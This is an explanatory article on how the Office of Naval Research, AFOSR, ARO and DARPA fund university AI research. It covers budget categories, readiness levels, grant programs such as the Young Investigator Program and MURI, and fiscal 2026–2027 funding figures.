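# The US Office of Naval Research and the other Pentagon funders of university AI research

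## The four funders and what the Pentagon calls basic research

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) is the part of the US Navy that plans and pays for scientific research. Much of that research takes place at universities, and some of it is on artificial intelligence. Three other Pentagon bodies fund AI research at American universities: the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), the Army Research Office (ARO) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). "Pentagon" is the common name for the Department of Defense, which has had the secondary name "Department of War" since September 2025.

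ONR, AFOSR and ARO are the service research offices, each belonging to one military department, while DARPA works for the Department of Defense as a whole. All four fund what the Pentagon calls basic research, a term with an official meaning in the defense budget, but they differ in how much of their work falls under it.

### The four bodies

*An Act To establish an Office of Naval Research*, passed by the U.S. Congress in 1946, put the new office directly under the Secretary of the Navy, where it remains. The office's purpose was to encourage research that would matter to future naval power. The act let the Navy sign research contracts with "educational or scientific institutions", pay them in advance and waive performance bonds (a contractor's financial guarantee that it will finish the job), which made the work easier for universities to take on. It also allowed the Secretary to transfer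 the Naval Research Laboratory, the Navy's own research center in Washington, to ONR. The laboratory still answers to the Chief of Naval Research, who heads ONR, so ONR runs a large laboratory as well as funding outside ones.

AFOSR began in October 1951 as a small staff office in an Air Force headquarters in Baltimore. According to AFOSR's *History*, it had very little money until the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In 1975, after a review recommended a single manager and a shift from in-house to outside research, the Air Force put AFOSR in charge of all its basic research. AFOSR joined the Air Force Research Laboratory in 1997 and is now part of its Foundational Technologies Directorate, according to the Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Force Research Laboratory* fact sheet. AFOSR also serves the Space Force. Its main job is to fund universities, companies and scientists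 elsewhere in the Air Force Research Laboratory.

ARO also dates from 1951. The Army Research Laboratory's *Who We Are* describes it as the Army's "extramural basic research arm", meaning that it funds research done outside the Army. It is based in Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, and is part of the Army Research Laboratory, which does the in-house science. ARO's scientists mostly judge and fund other people's projects. Under the Army Research Office's *Staff Research Program*, they can do some hands-on research to keep up their expertise, but only jointly with outside institutions.

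The Eisenhower administration created DARPA in 1958 in response to Sputnik. The agency reports to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, a civilian official, so it is not part of the Army, Navy or Air Force. Its job is to pursue large technical advances that the services might not attempt by themselves. DARPA has no laboratories and pays universities, companies and government laboratories to do the work. For example, the Naval Research Laboratory used DARPA money to run the final space-readiness tests on a satellite-servicing robot, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Science & Technology Strategy* (2026).

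### Basic, applied and advanced

The Pentagon sorts its spending on research, development, test and evaluation into eight numbered categories, 6.1 to 6.8. The first three make up "science and technology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022). The numbers appear in the codes for budget lines, which the Pentagon calls program elements. The Navy's main line for university science is 0601153N, where "06" stands for research and development and "01" for the first category.

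The definitions come from the Pentagon's financial regulation, in a chapter on budgeting, the Department of Defense's *Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation Appropriations* (2012). The 2017 edition, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, has the same wording for all three:

- **Basic research (6.1)** is systematic study aimed at fundamental knowledge, "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The fields must still relate to long-term national security needs.
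- **Applied research (6.2)** looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need". This work can go as far as rough laboratory hardware, provided the aim is to find out whether a solution is feasible. Developing a particular military system falls outside it.
- **Advanced technology development (6.3)** covers building components and combining them into prototypes for field experiments or simulated trials. The result should be proof that the technology works, "rather than the development of hardware for service use".

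These definitions classify work mostly by its purpose. A mathematical proof, a computer simulation and a laboratory experiment can each belong to 6.1 or 6.2, depending on what the work is for. Some 6.1 money pays for things other than research projects. Under the Pentagon's grant rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic research*, the term also covers graduate fellowships, research traineeships and scientific instruments.

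Much basic research is published in open journals, but the Pentagon's definition doesn't require it to be. In May 2026 the Army announced a Trusted Partner Program, through which ARO will pay selected universities and nonprofit institutes for both basic and applied projects. The work can be unclassified but restricted, Secret or Top Secret, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office to launch academic initiative for sensitive, high-impact research* (2026). The label "basic" describes a project's aim, so a student can't be certain from it that the results can be published.

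### Technology readiness levels

Besides the budget categories, the Pentagon uses technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that describes how mature a technology is. NASA devised the scale in the 1970s. The Pentagon adopted it in 2001, two years after congressional auditors warned that building immature technology into weapons raised the risk of delays and cost overruns.

The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, has separate tables of readiness levels for hardware and software. At level 1 for software, researchers have worked out basic principles, such as a mathematical formulation or a general algorithm. At level 2 they have a speculative application, supported at most by analysis on synthetic data. At level 3 they show in laboratory studies that the critical parts can work, and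 at level 4 they run the basic components together in a laboratory prototype. Levels 5 and 6 require realistic problems and a "relevant environment", one that reproduces the most important and most stressful conditions of actual use. Level 7 requires a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, level 8 requires a finished and tested system, and level 9 requires a record of successful missions.

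The two scales line up only roughly, since a readiness level records what a technology has already done and a budget category describes what the next piece of work is meant to achieve. The financial regulation ties 6.3 to levels 4, 5 and 6 but gives no levels for 6.1 or 6.2. The software table suggests levels for those two, because its examples of evidence include basic research activities at level 1 and applied research activities at level 2.

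### One idea in three stages

A hypothetical AI project shows how the definitions work. Suppose several robot boats are watching the same ship, and each has an uncertain estimate of the ship's distance. If two boats make independent estimates with a typical error of 2 kilometers each, averaging them cuts the typical error to about 1.4 kilometers. But if the second boat only repeats what it heard from the first, the error is still 2 kilometers. The usual formula still gives 1.4, so the combined estimate seems more precise than it is. In a large group, where messages travel by many routes, the boats may not be able to tell which reports share a source.

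A professor looks for a rule that combines such reports without ever overstating their certainty, and proves that the rule works for any network of robots. This is basic research, at level 1. The theorem would also hold for warehouse robots or weather stations.

In the next project, the team adapts the rule to naval sensors, because sonar and radar make different kinds of error and underwater messages arrive late or not at all. The team tests it on recorded data to see whether a group of uncrewed boats could use it to keep track of a vessel. The work now addresses a recognized military need, so it is applied research, at about level 3.

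In the third project, engineers install the software on prototype boats and take them to sea, which is advanced technology development. Success would show that the approach is feasible, but it would not give the Navy a product it could put into service.

Work near the boundary between two stages is hard to label. If the professor's first paper includes a simulation of boats with sonar-like errors, the theorem belongs at level 1 and the simulation arguably at level 2, even though the same person did both in the same month. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Definitions*, applied research "may not be severable from the related basic research", and the Pentagon's grant rules include a similar caveat in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applied research* (2020). The test for 6.1 is whether anyone has an application "in mind", so rewriting a proposal's introduction can also change its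 category.

A "demonstration at sea" could fall on either side of the upper boundary of science and technology. One good run on a calm day would not establish level 6, because the Pentagon's guidebook calls for evidence across the full range of intended conditions. But a prototype of the planned system tested in true operating conditions would be at level 7, which the financial regulation associates with 6.4, the first category beyond science and technology. The guidebook describes the test environment as perhaps the hardest thing for evaluators to interpret.

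For an outsider, a project's label is therefore good evidence of which part of the budget paid for it, but only moderate evidence of what the researchers did.

### How much of the range each office covers

Basic research is only one part of what ONR funds, and it could in principle pay for all three of the robot projects. Since 2000 the law has made it responsible for the Navy's basic research, applied research and advanced technology programs. The U.S. Code's *Office of Naval Research* section requires it to manage them in a way that helps technology move on to later development. ONR says it works from level 1 to level 6 or 7, which it calls "somewhat unique" among the services' innovation organizations. In 2026 it delivered an uncrewed ship, the Seahawk, to the fleet.

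AFOSR has a much narrower remit. Its *Broad Agency Announcement*, a standing invitation for proposals, describes the office's task as managing the basic research investment of the Air Force and Space Force. Other parts of the Air Force Research Laboratory handle applied research and advanced technology development. A professor who proved a theorem on an AFOSR grant would normally have to find a new sponsor to apply it to naval or Air Force sensors.

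ARO falls between the two, though much closer to AFOSR. Its main business is basic research, and the Army still describes it that way. But the new Trusted Partner Program also covers applied projects, at readiness levels up to advanced technology development, so as of late 2026 ARO does not handle basic research only. How much the program changes the office will depend on how much work the Army sends through it, and the first group of partners is a pilot.

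ONR spends across a wider range of categories than the other two service research offices, but DARPA also spends in all three.

### What the offices mean by AI research

"Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Autonomy" is one of 11 focus areas in ONR's 2026 strategy. ONR lists six research areas under it but does not define them. The table gives the ordinary meaning of each area and the AFOSR portfolio with the closest title.

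| ONR research area | What it usually means | Closest AFOSR portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning | Programs that improve by finding patterns in data | Science of Information, Computation, Learning, and Fusion |
| Adversarial AI and Autonomy | How an opponent could deceive or corrupt an AI system, and how to prevent it | Information Assurance and Cybersecurity |
| Intelligent and Collaborative Agents | Software or robots that plan, act and share work with each other or with people | Computational Cognition and Machine Intelligence |
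| Perception and Understanding | Turning camera, radar or sonar signals into an account of what is happening | Dynamic Data and Information Processing |
| Autonomous Systems Control | Steering and stabilizing a vehicle without a person at the controls | Dynamical Systems and Control Theory |
| Modeling and Simulation, Testing, and Verification and Validation | Checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need | None by title |

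The AFOSR titles come from *Information and Networks*, a group of ten AFOSR portfolios. The pairings are approximate. For instance, the theory of sharing uncertain observations would fit AFOSR's portfolio on learning and "fusion" (combining information from several sources), but at ONR it could fit under either agents or perception.

The last row of the table shows the clearest difference. ONR needs a research area for testing because some of its projects end in working prototypes, whereas AFOSR's basic research seldom gets that far. AFOSR's other portfolios lean toward theory and the study of minds: computational mathematics, mathematical optimization, complex networks, trust and influence, and neuroscience. The neuroscience portfolio can fund brain-inspired algorithms if they help test a theory of the brain or give AI new abilities.

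Neither set of headings covers all the AI work. ONR places human-machine teaming under "Human and Biological Systems" and lists further research on autonomy under aircraft and weapons. Defense One (2026) reported that Rachel Riley, the Chief of Naval Research, has also said industry cannot or will not solve the problem of making AI whose answers commanders can understand. None of the six titles mentions this problem, though it could fit under several.

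ARO is harder to compare because the Army does not group its AI research under a similar single heading. The Army Research Laboratory's *What We Do* says the laboratory organizes both its in-house and its outside research by 11 "competencies". The Trusted Partner Program counts information sciences among its six core fields and lists "applied artificial intelligence" as one of the topics that cut across them, along with hypersonics and biomanufacturing. A computer scientist looking for Army money would therefore have to start with the scientific problem, such as how to combine unreliable information, and find the ARO scientist who covers it.

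## How ONR grants and the Young Investigator Program work

ONR divides its research into standing portfolios, each in one field. A program officer, who is a scientist in that field, runs the portfolio and recommends which proposals to fund, so an applicant for AI money starts by finding the right program officer. ONR normally funds university research through grants.

### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

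A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the government expects to have little involvement in the work. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but government scientists expect to take a substantial part in the project. Under a contract, the government buys a specified product or service for its own use. Contractors can earn a profit, but the Office of Naval Research (ONR) allows none on grants or cooperative agreements. A professor with an ONR grant must submit reports, but the grant excludes the delivery of software, prototypes or other hardware.

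The type of funding also affects what researchers can publish. The Pentagon classes basic research (6.1) anywhere and applied research (6.2) on a university campus as "contracted fundamental research". ONR does not restrict publication of unclassified work in this category unless a law, regulation or executive order requires it. In the earlier robot boat example, the professor could normally publish both the theorem and the campus study of sonar and radar data. The sea trial is 6.3 work, so it would fall outside the category. ONR usually funds such work by contract and may want to review papers before publication. Campus 6.2 work can also be restricted, but only in rare cases where it would probably reveal how a military system performs and the award records the restriction.

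### From first contact to yearly report

ONR's standing funding notice is the Long Range Broad Agency Announcement. It covers most of ONR's science and technology, and researchers can respond at any time of year. Special competitions such as the Young Investigator Program have their own notices and deadlines.

An applicant first decides which program officer to approach. The Office of Naval Research funds AI work through several portfolios. One, called "Machine Learning, Reasoning and Intelligence", is in its mathematics and computer science division. Other departments have portfolios on bio-inspired autonomous systems, human interaction with autonomous systems, and swarms of cooperating vehicles. An early email or call lets the officer explain what the portfolio needs and whether the idea fits.

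The applicant then usually sends a white paper, a short description of the idea with a rough cost. The program officer reads it and advises the applicant whether to submit a full proposal. An applicant advised against it can normally still submit one, though with poor prospects.

The university, rather than the professor, submits the full proposal through Grants.gov. The form has a box for the program officer's name and office code, and ONR may reject a proposal that leaves out the code. The program officer and other government scientists then judge the proposal on scientific merit, relevance to the Navy, the team's abilities and cost. Contractors may advise them, but only government employees can decide. Proposals compete for the same money, but ONR does not formally score them against each other because they aren't written to a common description of work.

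If the scientists recommend an award, the file goes to ONR's contracts and grants office. Staff there analyze the costs, confirm that funds are available and check that the university can manage the money. ONR also assesses the researchers' foreign funding and affiliations for security risks. A grants officer, who can stop an award but does not choose which research to fund, makes the final commitment by signing the award. Until then the government owes nothing, and a university that starts work early does so at its own risk.

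After the award, the researcher sends ONR a progress report each year and attends program review meetings. For basic research, ONR may also ask peer reviewers from universities, industry and government to evaluate the work. It uses their reviews in part to decide which projects to keep funding.

Outside academics thus have a clearer role after ONR makes an award than before. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university computer science, outside reviewers normally assess a proposal before the agency decides. An ONR program officer can back an unusual idea without first persuading an academic panel, but an applicant whose idea doesn't interest the officer has few other ways to get ONR funding.

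### The 2025 order on grant oversight

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which added a political review of grants to the scientific one. Each agency head must designate a senior appointee to set up reviews of new funding notices and discretionary grants (those the agency is free to award or refuse). Reviewers assess whether the money would serve the agency's priorities and the national interest. Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice, and appointees must exercise their own judgment.

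The order also tells agencies to prefer institutions with lower overhead rates when other things are equal. It directs them to write grant terms that allow termination "for convenience", so an agency can end a project even if the researchers have done nothing wrong.

ONR's funding notices reflect the order unevenly. In the posting for its *Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)* (2026), ONR cites the order and asks for proposals that advance the priorities of both the administration and the Pentagon. But the Young Investigator Program's 2027 notice describes selection the same way as the 2026 notice, which predates the order. In that description, ONR's scientists recommend proposals and a grants officer signs the awards. The 2027 notice doesn't mention that an appointee may also have a say, which means a proposal can now fail for reasons unrelated to the program officer's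 opinion of it.

### The Young Investigator Program

The Young Investigator Program (YIP), which ONR began in 1985, supports professors early in their careers. A winner typically receives $750,000 over three years, at up to $250,000 a year. For fiscal 2027, ONR plans to make up to 25 awards, worth $18.75 million in total. Applications closed on October 30, 2026. ONR expects to notify winners in February 2027 and start the grants in April.

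An applicant must:

- be a US citizen, national or permanent resident
- have received a PhD or equivalent degree on or after January 1, 2019
- hold a first or second full-time tenure-track post, or an equivalent one, at a US university or eligible nonprofit
- not have tenure, and not have won the award before.

Each applicant may submit one proposal, for basic or applied research, and must lead the project without a co-principal investigator. ONR will not consider an application without at least one letter in which the university commits itself to the applicant's career, for instance by offering laboratory money or time away from teaching.

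ONR judges the proposals on five criteria that it calls "equally important": technical merit, fit with naval priorities, the applicant's record, the dean's letter of support, and the budget. The letter may do little to separate candidates, even though on paper it counts as much as technical merit, because most universities that support an application will write a strong one.

The money can pay for the professor's summer salary, graduate students, supplies, travel and other reasonable research costs. Laptops and other general-purpose equipment qualify only if the project will be their main or only use. Overhead, the university's charge for buildings and administration, also comes out of the award. If a university charged 60% on every dollar of direct costs, $250,000 a year would leave about $156,000 for the research. That might support one or two students and part of the professor's summer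 salary.

ONR makes no more than five awards in each of its five science and technology departments. A proposal on machine learning theory would normally compete with work on cybersecurity, electronics and quantum information, while one on human-machine teaming would go to the department that studies human performance. The cap prevents any one department from receiving most of the awards, but AI projects can win in several departments.

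The size of the program did not change between the 2026 and 2027 notices, but the Office of Naval Research asked for less in the earlier one:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest PhD date | January 1, 2018 | January 1, 2019 |
| Deadline | August 1, 2025 | October 30, 2026 |
| Planned start | January 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |
| ONR focus area | No need to name one | Applicant must name one of 11 |
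| Plan for measuring progress | Schedule and milestones | Schedule, milestones, goals and benchmarks |
| "Gold Standard Science" | No requirement | Applicant must describe how they follow it |

"Gold Standard Science" comes from a May 2025 executive order that calls for research to be reproducible, transparent and open about error. The requirement to name a focus area may matter more to an AI researcher. AI and autonomy together form one focus area, so ONR could now count AI proposals directly. It would still miss some, because an applicant working on robot teams could reasonably choose undersea systems instead.

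### Who wins

The odds of winning a Young Investigator award fell between the 2025 and 2026 classes, as applications grew by roughly two-fifths and the number of awards hardly changed. The Office of Naval Research's *2025 Young Investigators* (2024) reports 24 winners from more than 230 applicants, or about 10%. Its *2026 Young Investigators* (2026) reports 23 winners from about 330 applicants, or 7%, who shared about $17 million.

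ONR listed artificial intelligence and autonomous operations among the topics for the 2025 class, and machine learning, autonomous operations and dexterous robotics among those for 2026. The announcements don't give the number of awards in each topic, so they don't show what share went to AI. Any count would also need a rule for borderline topics such as dexterous robotics, where a project might concern learning algorithms or the mechanics of a robot hand.

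Kevin Leahy of Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) won $707,000 to study how teams of underwater robots can cooperate when they can barely communicate, the same difficulty as in the robot-boat example. GPS and cameras work poorly underwater, and sound carries little data. According to WPI's *Professor Kevin Leahy Awarded Office of Naval Research Young Investigator Award*, Leahy's team wants to find the least information the robots must exchange and when they most need it. The robots would infer the rest. The project comes under ONR's program on cooperative swarms, which is in the sea warfare department, not the one that runs the machine learning portfolio.

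Leahy's case also shows that ONR accepts researchers longer after the PhD than many other Pentagon early-career programs do. Leahy earned a PhD in 2017 and was in the final year of eligibility for the ONR award, but was already too late for many of the others. In the early 2020s, a typical early-career award from AFOSR was $450,000 over three years. ARO's equivalent paid up to $360,000 over three years, and DARPA's paid up to $500,000 over two years, with a possible third year for the strongest projects. ONR's standard award was the largest in total, but DARPA's paid about as much per year.

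ONR invites YIP winners to apply for ordinary grants afterward but doesn't guarantee them one. Losing applicants can also be considered for an ordinary grant, but historically few have received one.

The later success of past winners is weak evidence that the award helped their careers. ONR picks people who already have strong records and whose universities have promised to back them, so many would probably have done well anyway. A fair test would compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but that is difficult for anyone outside the government because ONR keeps proposals confidential and does not publish a ranking.

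### Large team grants

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) pays for teams that span several fields and often several universities. The three service research offices run it together. With an ordinary ONR grant, the researcher can propose the question, but in MURI the offices choose the topics and teams compete to work on them. Only US universities can receive the money. Companies and government laboratories may collaborate if someone else pays for their part.

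For fiscal 2026, teams submitted 451 white papers. A panel of experts narrowed these to 74 full proposals, and the Pentagon chose 20, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), which carries the Pentagon's October 29 release. The awards involve 57 institutions and total $150 million. They average $7.5 million over five years, about ten times a YIP award.

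This round was smaller than the one two years before, when the Department of Defense (2024) announced $221 million for 30 teams. The Pentagon also announced the winners late, almost six months after grants were originally due to start on May 1, 2026. Teams had submitted their full proposals by September 5, 2025.

ONR offered nine of the 22 topics in the Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* (2025). Judging by their titles, three concern AI:

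- "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI"
- "Brain-inspired Large Neural Models for Intelligent Robots"
- "Continuous Improvement and Assessment to Achieve Autonomous Skilled Performance".

AFOSR also offered an AI topic, on ethics and adaptive learning systems, and ARO offered one on organizing knowledge for machine learning. There were only 20 awards for the 22 topics, so at least two topics received nothing, and more did if any topic received more than one award. The list is good evidence of what ONR wanted to study, but not of which AI projects it paid for.

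ONR makes MURI awards as grants, which normally involve little government participation, but it manages them somewhat like cooperative agreements. According to the same funding notice, much of MURI's success comes from "close management" by program officers and their active guidance of the research, so a team leader can expect more contact with ONR than under a typical grant.

### Instrument grants and research fellows

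The three service research offices also jointly run the Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP), which helps universities buy research equipment. For fiscal 2027 it has $28 million, for awards of $50,000 to $3 million each. Applications closed on November 6, 2026. Applicants had to explain how the equipment would help their research and help them educate students through research.

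DURIP is smaller than it was. In fiscal 2025 the Department of Defense awarded $43 million to 112 researchers at 64 institutions, or about $384,000 each. At that average, $28 million would pay for about 73 awards. DURIP can complement a YIP grant, because a single expensive instrument could use up most of a young professor's $750,000.

ONR's newest award pays for a professor's time and advice. In August 2026, ONR named the first 12 Chief of Naval Research Fellows from more than 180 nominees at about 70 institutions. Each fellow receives a $150,000 stipend and $50,000 for travel during a one-year term, according to ONR's *Debut Dozen* (2026). Fellows must be tenured associate professors or recently promoted full professors, so professors become eligible at about the career stage where YIP eligibility ends.

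Fellows spend about four days a month at ONR. They learn how program officers develop programs and how the Navy's budget process works. They also review proposals and suggest new research topics. ONR planned to appoint five fellows, but its leaders raised the number to 12 to cover all the focus areas in the new strategy. Two of the 12 are from the University of Texas at Austin, where researchers are developing pairs of robots that cooperate to 3D-print objects, according to UT News' *2 UT Faculty Selected for Inaugural Cohort of Navy Research Fellows* (2026).

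The fellowship lets a few academics take part in ONR's decisions before it makes an award. ONR hopes they will return to campus as advocates for the Navy, with a better understanding of its problems. They will also know the program officers and how those officers judge proposals, which could give them an advantage over other applicants when they next apply for a grant.

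## How much money there is, and how much of it goes to AI

ONR says its budget is roughly $3 billion a year. Only a small part of that goes to professors working on AI, and outsiders cannot work out the exact share from the published budget.

Four sums are easy to confuse: a funder's total budget, the basic research money within it, the money that reaches universities, and the part of that money that pays for AI. The basic research money and the university money overlap only partly, because universities also do applied research and some basic research money stays in the military's own laboratories.

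### Basic research at the four bodies

The first two sums come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of the research lines in the defense budget. The April 2026 edition gives the amounts Congress enacted for fiscal 2026 and the amounts the President requested for fiscal 2027. The table leaves out money from a separate 2025 budget law, known as reconciliation, which added $29 million to basic research for the Army, $12.5 million for DARPA and $8 million for the Navy.

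| | Basic research, 2026 enacted | Basic research, 2027 requested | Change | All science and technology, 2026 enacted | Basic research share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | $596.5 million | $525.4 million | −12% | $3.42 billion | 17% |
| Army | $525.1 million | $396.1 million | −25% | $4.00 billion | 13% |
| Air Force | $407.6 million | $387.9 million | −5% | $3.35 billion | 12% |
| DARPA | $345.1 million | $387.6 million | +12% | $4.19 billion | 8% |

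Of the four, the Navy has the most money for basic research and devotes the largest share of its science and technology budget to it. Basic research was also about 8% of DARPA's whole 2026 budget, which was $4.32 billion including management costs. DARPA is important to universities despite this low percentage, because its basic research budget was more than half the size of the Navy's and universities can also compete for its much larger applied programs. Under the 2027 request, DARPA would have almost exactly as much basic research money as the Air Force.

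Each service's total covers more than its research office's grants to outside researchers. The Army figure includes in-house science at the Army Research Laboratory as well as ARO's grants, and the Air Force figure includes some money for in-house scientists. The table leaves out the Space Force's separate basic research budget of about $37 million. Universities and government laboratories do most of the work under the Navy's main basic research line, according to *Defense Research Sciences*, a summary by HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending. The summary does not give separate amounts for the two.

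ONR's "roughly $3 billion" is close to the Navy's total for science and technology, so it includes applied research and prototypes. That total was $2.81 billion in 2025 and $3.42 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $2.52 billion, which makes the average about $2.9 billion. The two figures can't match exactly, because ONR also handles money from other parts of the Pentagon, and the Navy total includes items far from university grants, such as $121.6 million for work on nuclear re-entry systems.

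The 2027 request would cut basic research while raising Pentagon funding for all research and development from $210 billion in 2026 to $344 billion, counting reconciliation money in both years. Basic research would make up about 0.6% of the new total. The Navy's applied research would fall faster than its basic research, by $400 million or 30%, which matters to AI researchers whose work has moved from theory to applications such as naval sensors.

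The same request proposes a deeper cut for civilian science than for defense research. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) lists cuts of 9% to defense basic research and 54.7% to the National Science Foundation. If Congress agreed to both, ONR would provide a larger share of university computer science funding, despite having less to spend. But Congress often doesn't agree to proposed cuts. By June 2026, House action had put the National Science Foundation at $7 billion, against a request of about $4 billion, according to Southern Illinois University's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026), which reproduces a table from an association of public universities.

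### The Navy's university line

The Navy pays for basic research through two program elements. The larger, Defense Research Sciences (0601153N), supports ordinary grants and work in government laboratories. The smaller is University Research Initiatives (0601103N). HigherGov's *University Research Initiatives* lists its main uses as the Navy's share of MURI team grants and DURIP instrument grants, presidential awards for early-career scientists, and support for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Congress has also used this program element to fund projects it chose, including digital radar.

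Funding for University Research Initiatives reached $170 million in fiscal 2022. The Navy spent $113.2 million through its budget line of that name in 2025, and Congress enacted $68.9 million for 2026. The Pentagon's budget list shows no funding for the Navy line in 2027, but the Army and Air Force lines continue, with requests of $63.1 million and $91.4 million.

A blank entry could mean that the Navy plans to stop funding these activities or that it has moved them to another line. Either way, the totals suggest a cut in money. If the Navy had moved the full $68.9 million into Defense Research Sciences, that line should have grown by about as much, but the Navy requested $525.4 million for it, slightly less than the 2026 amount of $527.6 million.

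There is no sign of a transfer to a central Pentagon account either. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the increase in defense-wide basic research at $13.7 million. DARPA's increase alone is $42.6 million, so the rest of the defense-wide total falls by about $29 million. That remainder could still include a transfer, but only if other central programs were cut by more than about $29 million in total.

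Some of the activities will probably survive. ONR is still sponsoring the instrument competition for fiscal 2027, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Department of War Defense University Research Instrumentation Program* still calls the competition "one element of the University Research Initiatives". ONR also has MURI teams partway through five-year grants. If ONR pays for both out of Defense Research Sciences, it will have less for everything else in that budget line, including ordinary grants to single professors.

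### What Congress has done

The 2027 figures are a request, and Congress has a record of giving the Navy's university budget line more than the Navy asks for. The U.S. Navy's *University Research Initiatives* (2019) budget justification shows $161.4 million for fiscal 2019, including $42 million that Congress added for its own priorities.

The House and Senate disagreed about where the Navy's basic research money should go in fiscal 2026. The table below gives the figures, in millions of dollars, from Southern Illinois University's page.

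| Navy line | Request | House | Senate | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Research Initiatives | 67.3 | 96.6 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Defense Research Sciences | 511.2 | 490.3 | 523.2 | 528.2 |
| Both | 578.5 | 586.8 | 592.2 | 597.2 |

The House wanted to protect the university line partly at the expense of the other line. The Senate's figure for the university line prevailed, but the two lines together received nearly $19 million more than the President had requested. The Pentagon's list shows slightly lower amounts than the final agreement, probably because the same law cut $157 million from the Navy's research account as a whole. That cut appears in *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Navy*, part of OpenOMB's public database of budget office documents. The President signed the law on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year it funded.

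The 2027 spending bill is also running late. Neither it nor the separate defense policy bill had become law by September 3, when the Congressional Research Service updated its *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). By then the House Appropriations Committee had approved its version of the spending bill, with $221 billion for research and development. Defense One (2026) reported that this was $2.2 billion above the request, and that the two armed services committees had also proposed increases. All three committees wanted more for Navy research. But basic research is only about 1% of the Pentagon's regular research request, so a larger total could easily leave the university line at zero.

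The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill in mid-November. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* proposes adding $92 billion to the regular request for what the committee calls critical areas, such as munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding. Basic research isn't among the examples, though the committee doesn't present the list as complete.

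The University of Washington's *Senate Republicans Release Last of FY27 Appropriations Bills* said full-year bills would probably slip into the new year, when Democrats control both chambers. Before the August recess, the House passed a stopgap that would continue current funding levels to December 4, and Senate leaders proposed one to December 11. The Senate version would also delay a proposed rule requiring senior political appointees to approve grants across the government. Stopgaps make it harder for ONR to plan. Its 2027 Young Investigator grants should start in April, and program officers may have to choose winners before they know their budgets for the year.

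### The dispute over overhead

Congress has also limited how far the Pentagon can reduce the overhead it pays universities. In 2025 the Pentagon tried to cap overhead at 15% of direct research costs on new university awards. University associations sued, and a federal court blocked the policy.

The cap would have made a large difference to individual grants. In the earlier example of a Young Investigator award, a 60% overhead rate left about $156,000 a year for the research. A 15% rate would leave about $217,000. Supporters of a cap can reasonably point out that the extra $61,000 would pay for another student. Universities answer that they would have to find other money to heat the laboratory, run the computers and meet federal accounting rules. The supporters' argument is fairly strong for a theorist who needs an office and a laptop, but weaker for someone who tests underwater robots in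 a university tank.

Congress sided with the universities in the fiscal 2026 spending law, which prevents the Pentagon from reducing overhead rates below their 2024 levels, according to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications. The company's summary is weak evidence of the law's exact wording, which may contain exceptions. Conditions in a yearly spending law normally expire with it, so Congress would have to renew the protection. The August 2025 order on grant oversight still favors institutions with lower overhead when other things are equal.

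### Why the AI share is hard to state

In fiscal 2026 the Army's budget had three lines named for artificial intelligence and machine learning: $17 million for basic research, $13.7 million for applied research and $37.5 million for advanced technology development, for a total of $68.2 million. That was a minimum for the Army's AI research, because ARO could also support machine learning from its general lines. The 2027 request has nothing under any of the three names. The Army may have moved some of the work to lines with broader titles, in which case its AI spending will be as hard to trace as the Navy's.

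The Navy has no budget line named for AI in basic research, applied research or advanced technology development. Its only research line with AI in the title is for undersea systems. That line is $29.3 million in 2026 and falls under 6.4, the stage after science and technology, so counting it as university AI research would be a mistake. Budget line titles don't show how much AI the Navy funds under other names.

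According to HigherGov's summary of the Navy's 2026 budget text, some of the AI work is in the project for command, communications, intelligence and space, one of several large projects in the Defense Research Sciences line. That project also covers data science, quantum information, secure communications, cybersecurity, electromagnetic warfare and sensing. Human-machine teaming and bio-inspired robotics are in a different project, on human and biological systems. The summary gives no amount for AI in either project.

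The Young Investigator Program is in another budget project, for education and outreach, so Kevin Leahy's award for cooperating underwater robots is probably counted there, even though the research concerns autonomy. MURI grants on generative AI or robot learning would come under University Research Initiatives, at least until 2027. Someone who counted only the project that mentions AI would miss all of these awards and wrongly include much research on radios and sensors.

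A rough estimate can start from Defense Research Sciences, which received $527.6 million in 2026. Its largest project is on the ocean, atmosphere and space, and materials, electronics and medicine also receive large amounts. If AI received between 5% and 15% of the line, that would be $26 million to $79 million a year. Some of that would stay in government laboratories, while MURI and applied research would add to the university total. These percentages are guesses, but they suggest that ONR spends tens of millions of dollars a year on university AI research. For the figure to reach hundreds of millions, AI would have to receive much of the money that the Navy says it spends on oceanography and materials science.

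The National Science Foundation surveys research spending by agency and field, but the closest standard field to AI is computer and information sciences. That field also includes databases, networks and programming languages, and it can miss AI research that universities classify as engineering, psychology or neuroscience. A survey figure for Navy-funded computer science would therefore be useful only as a check on estimates of the Navy's AI spending.

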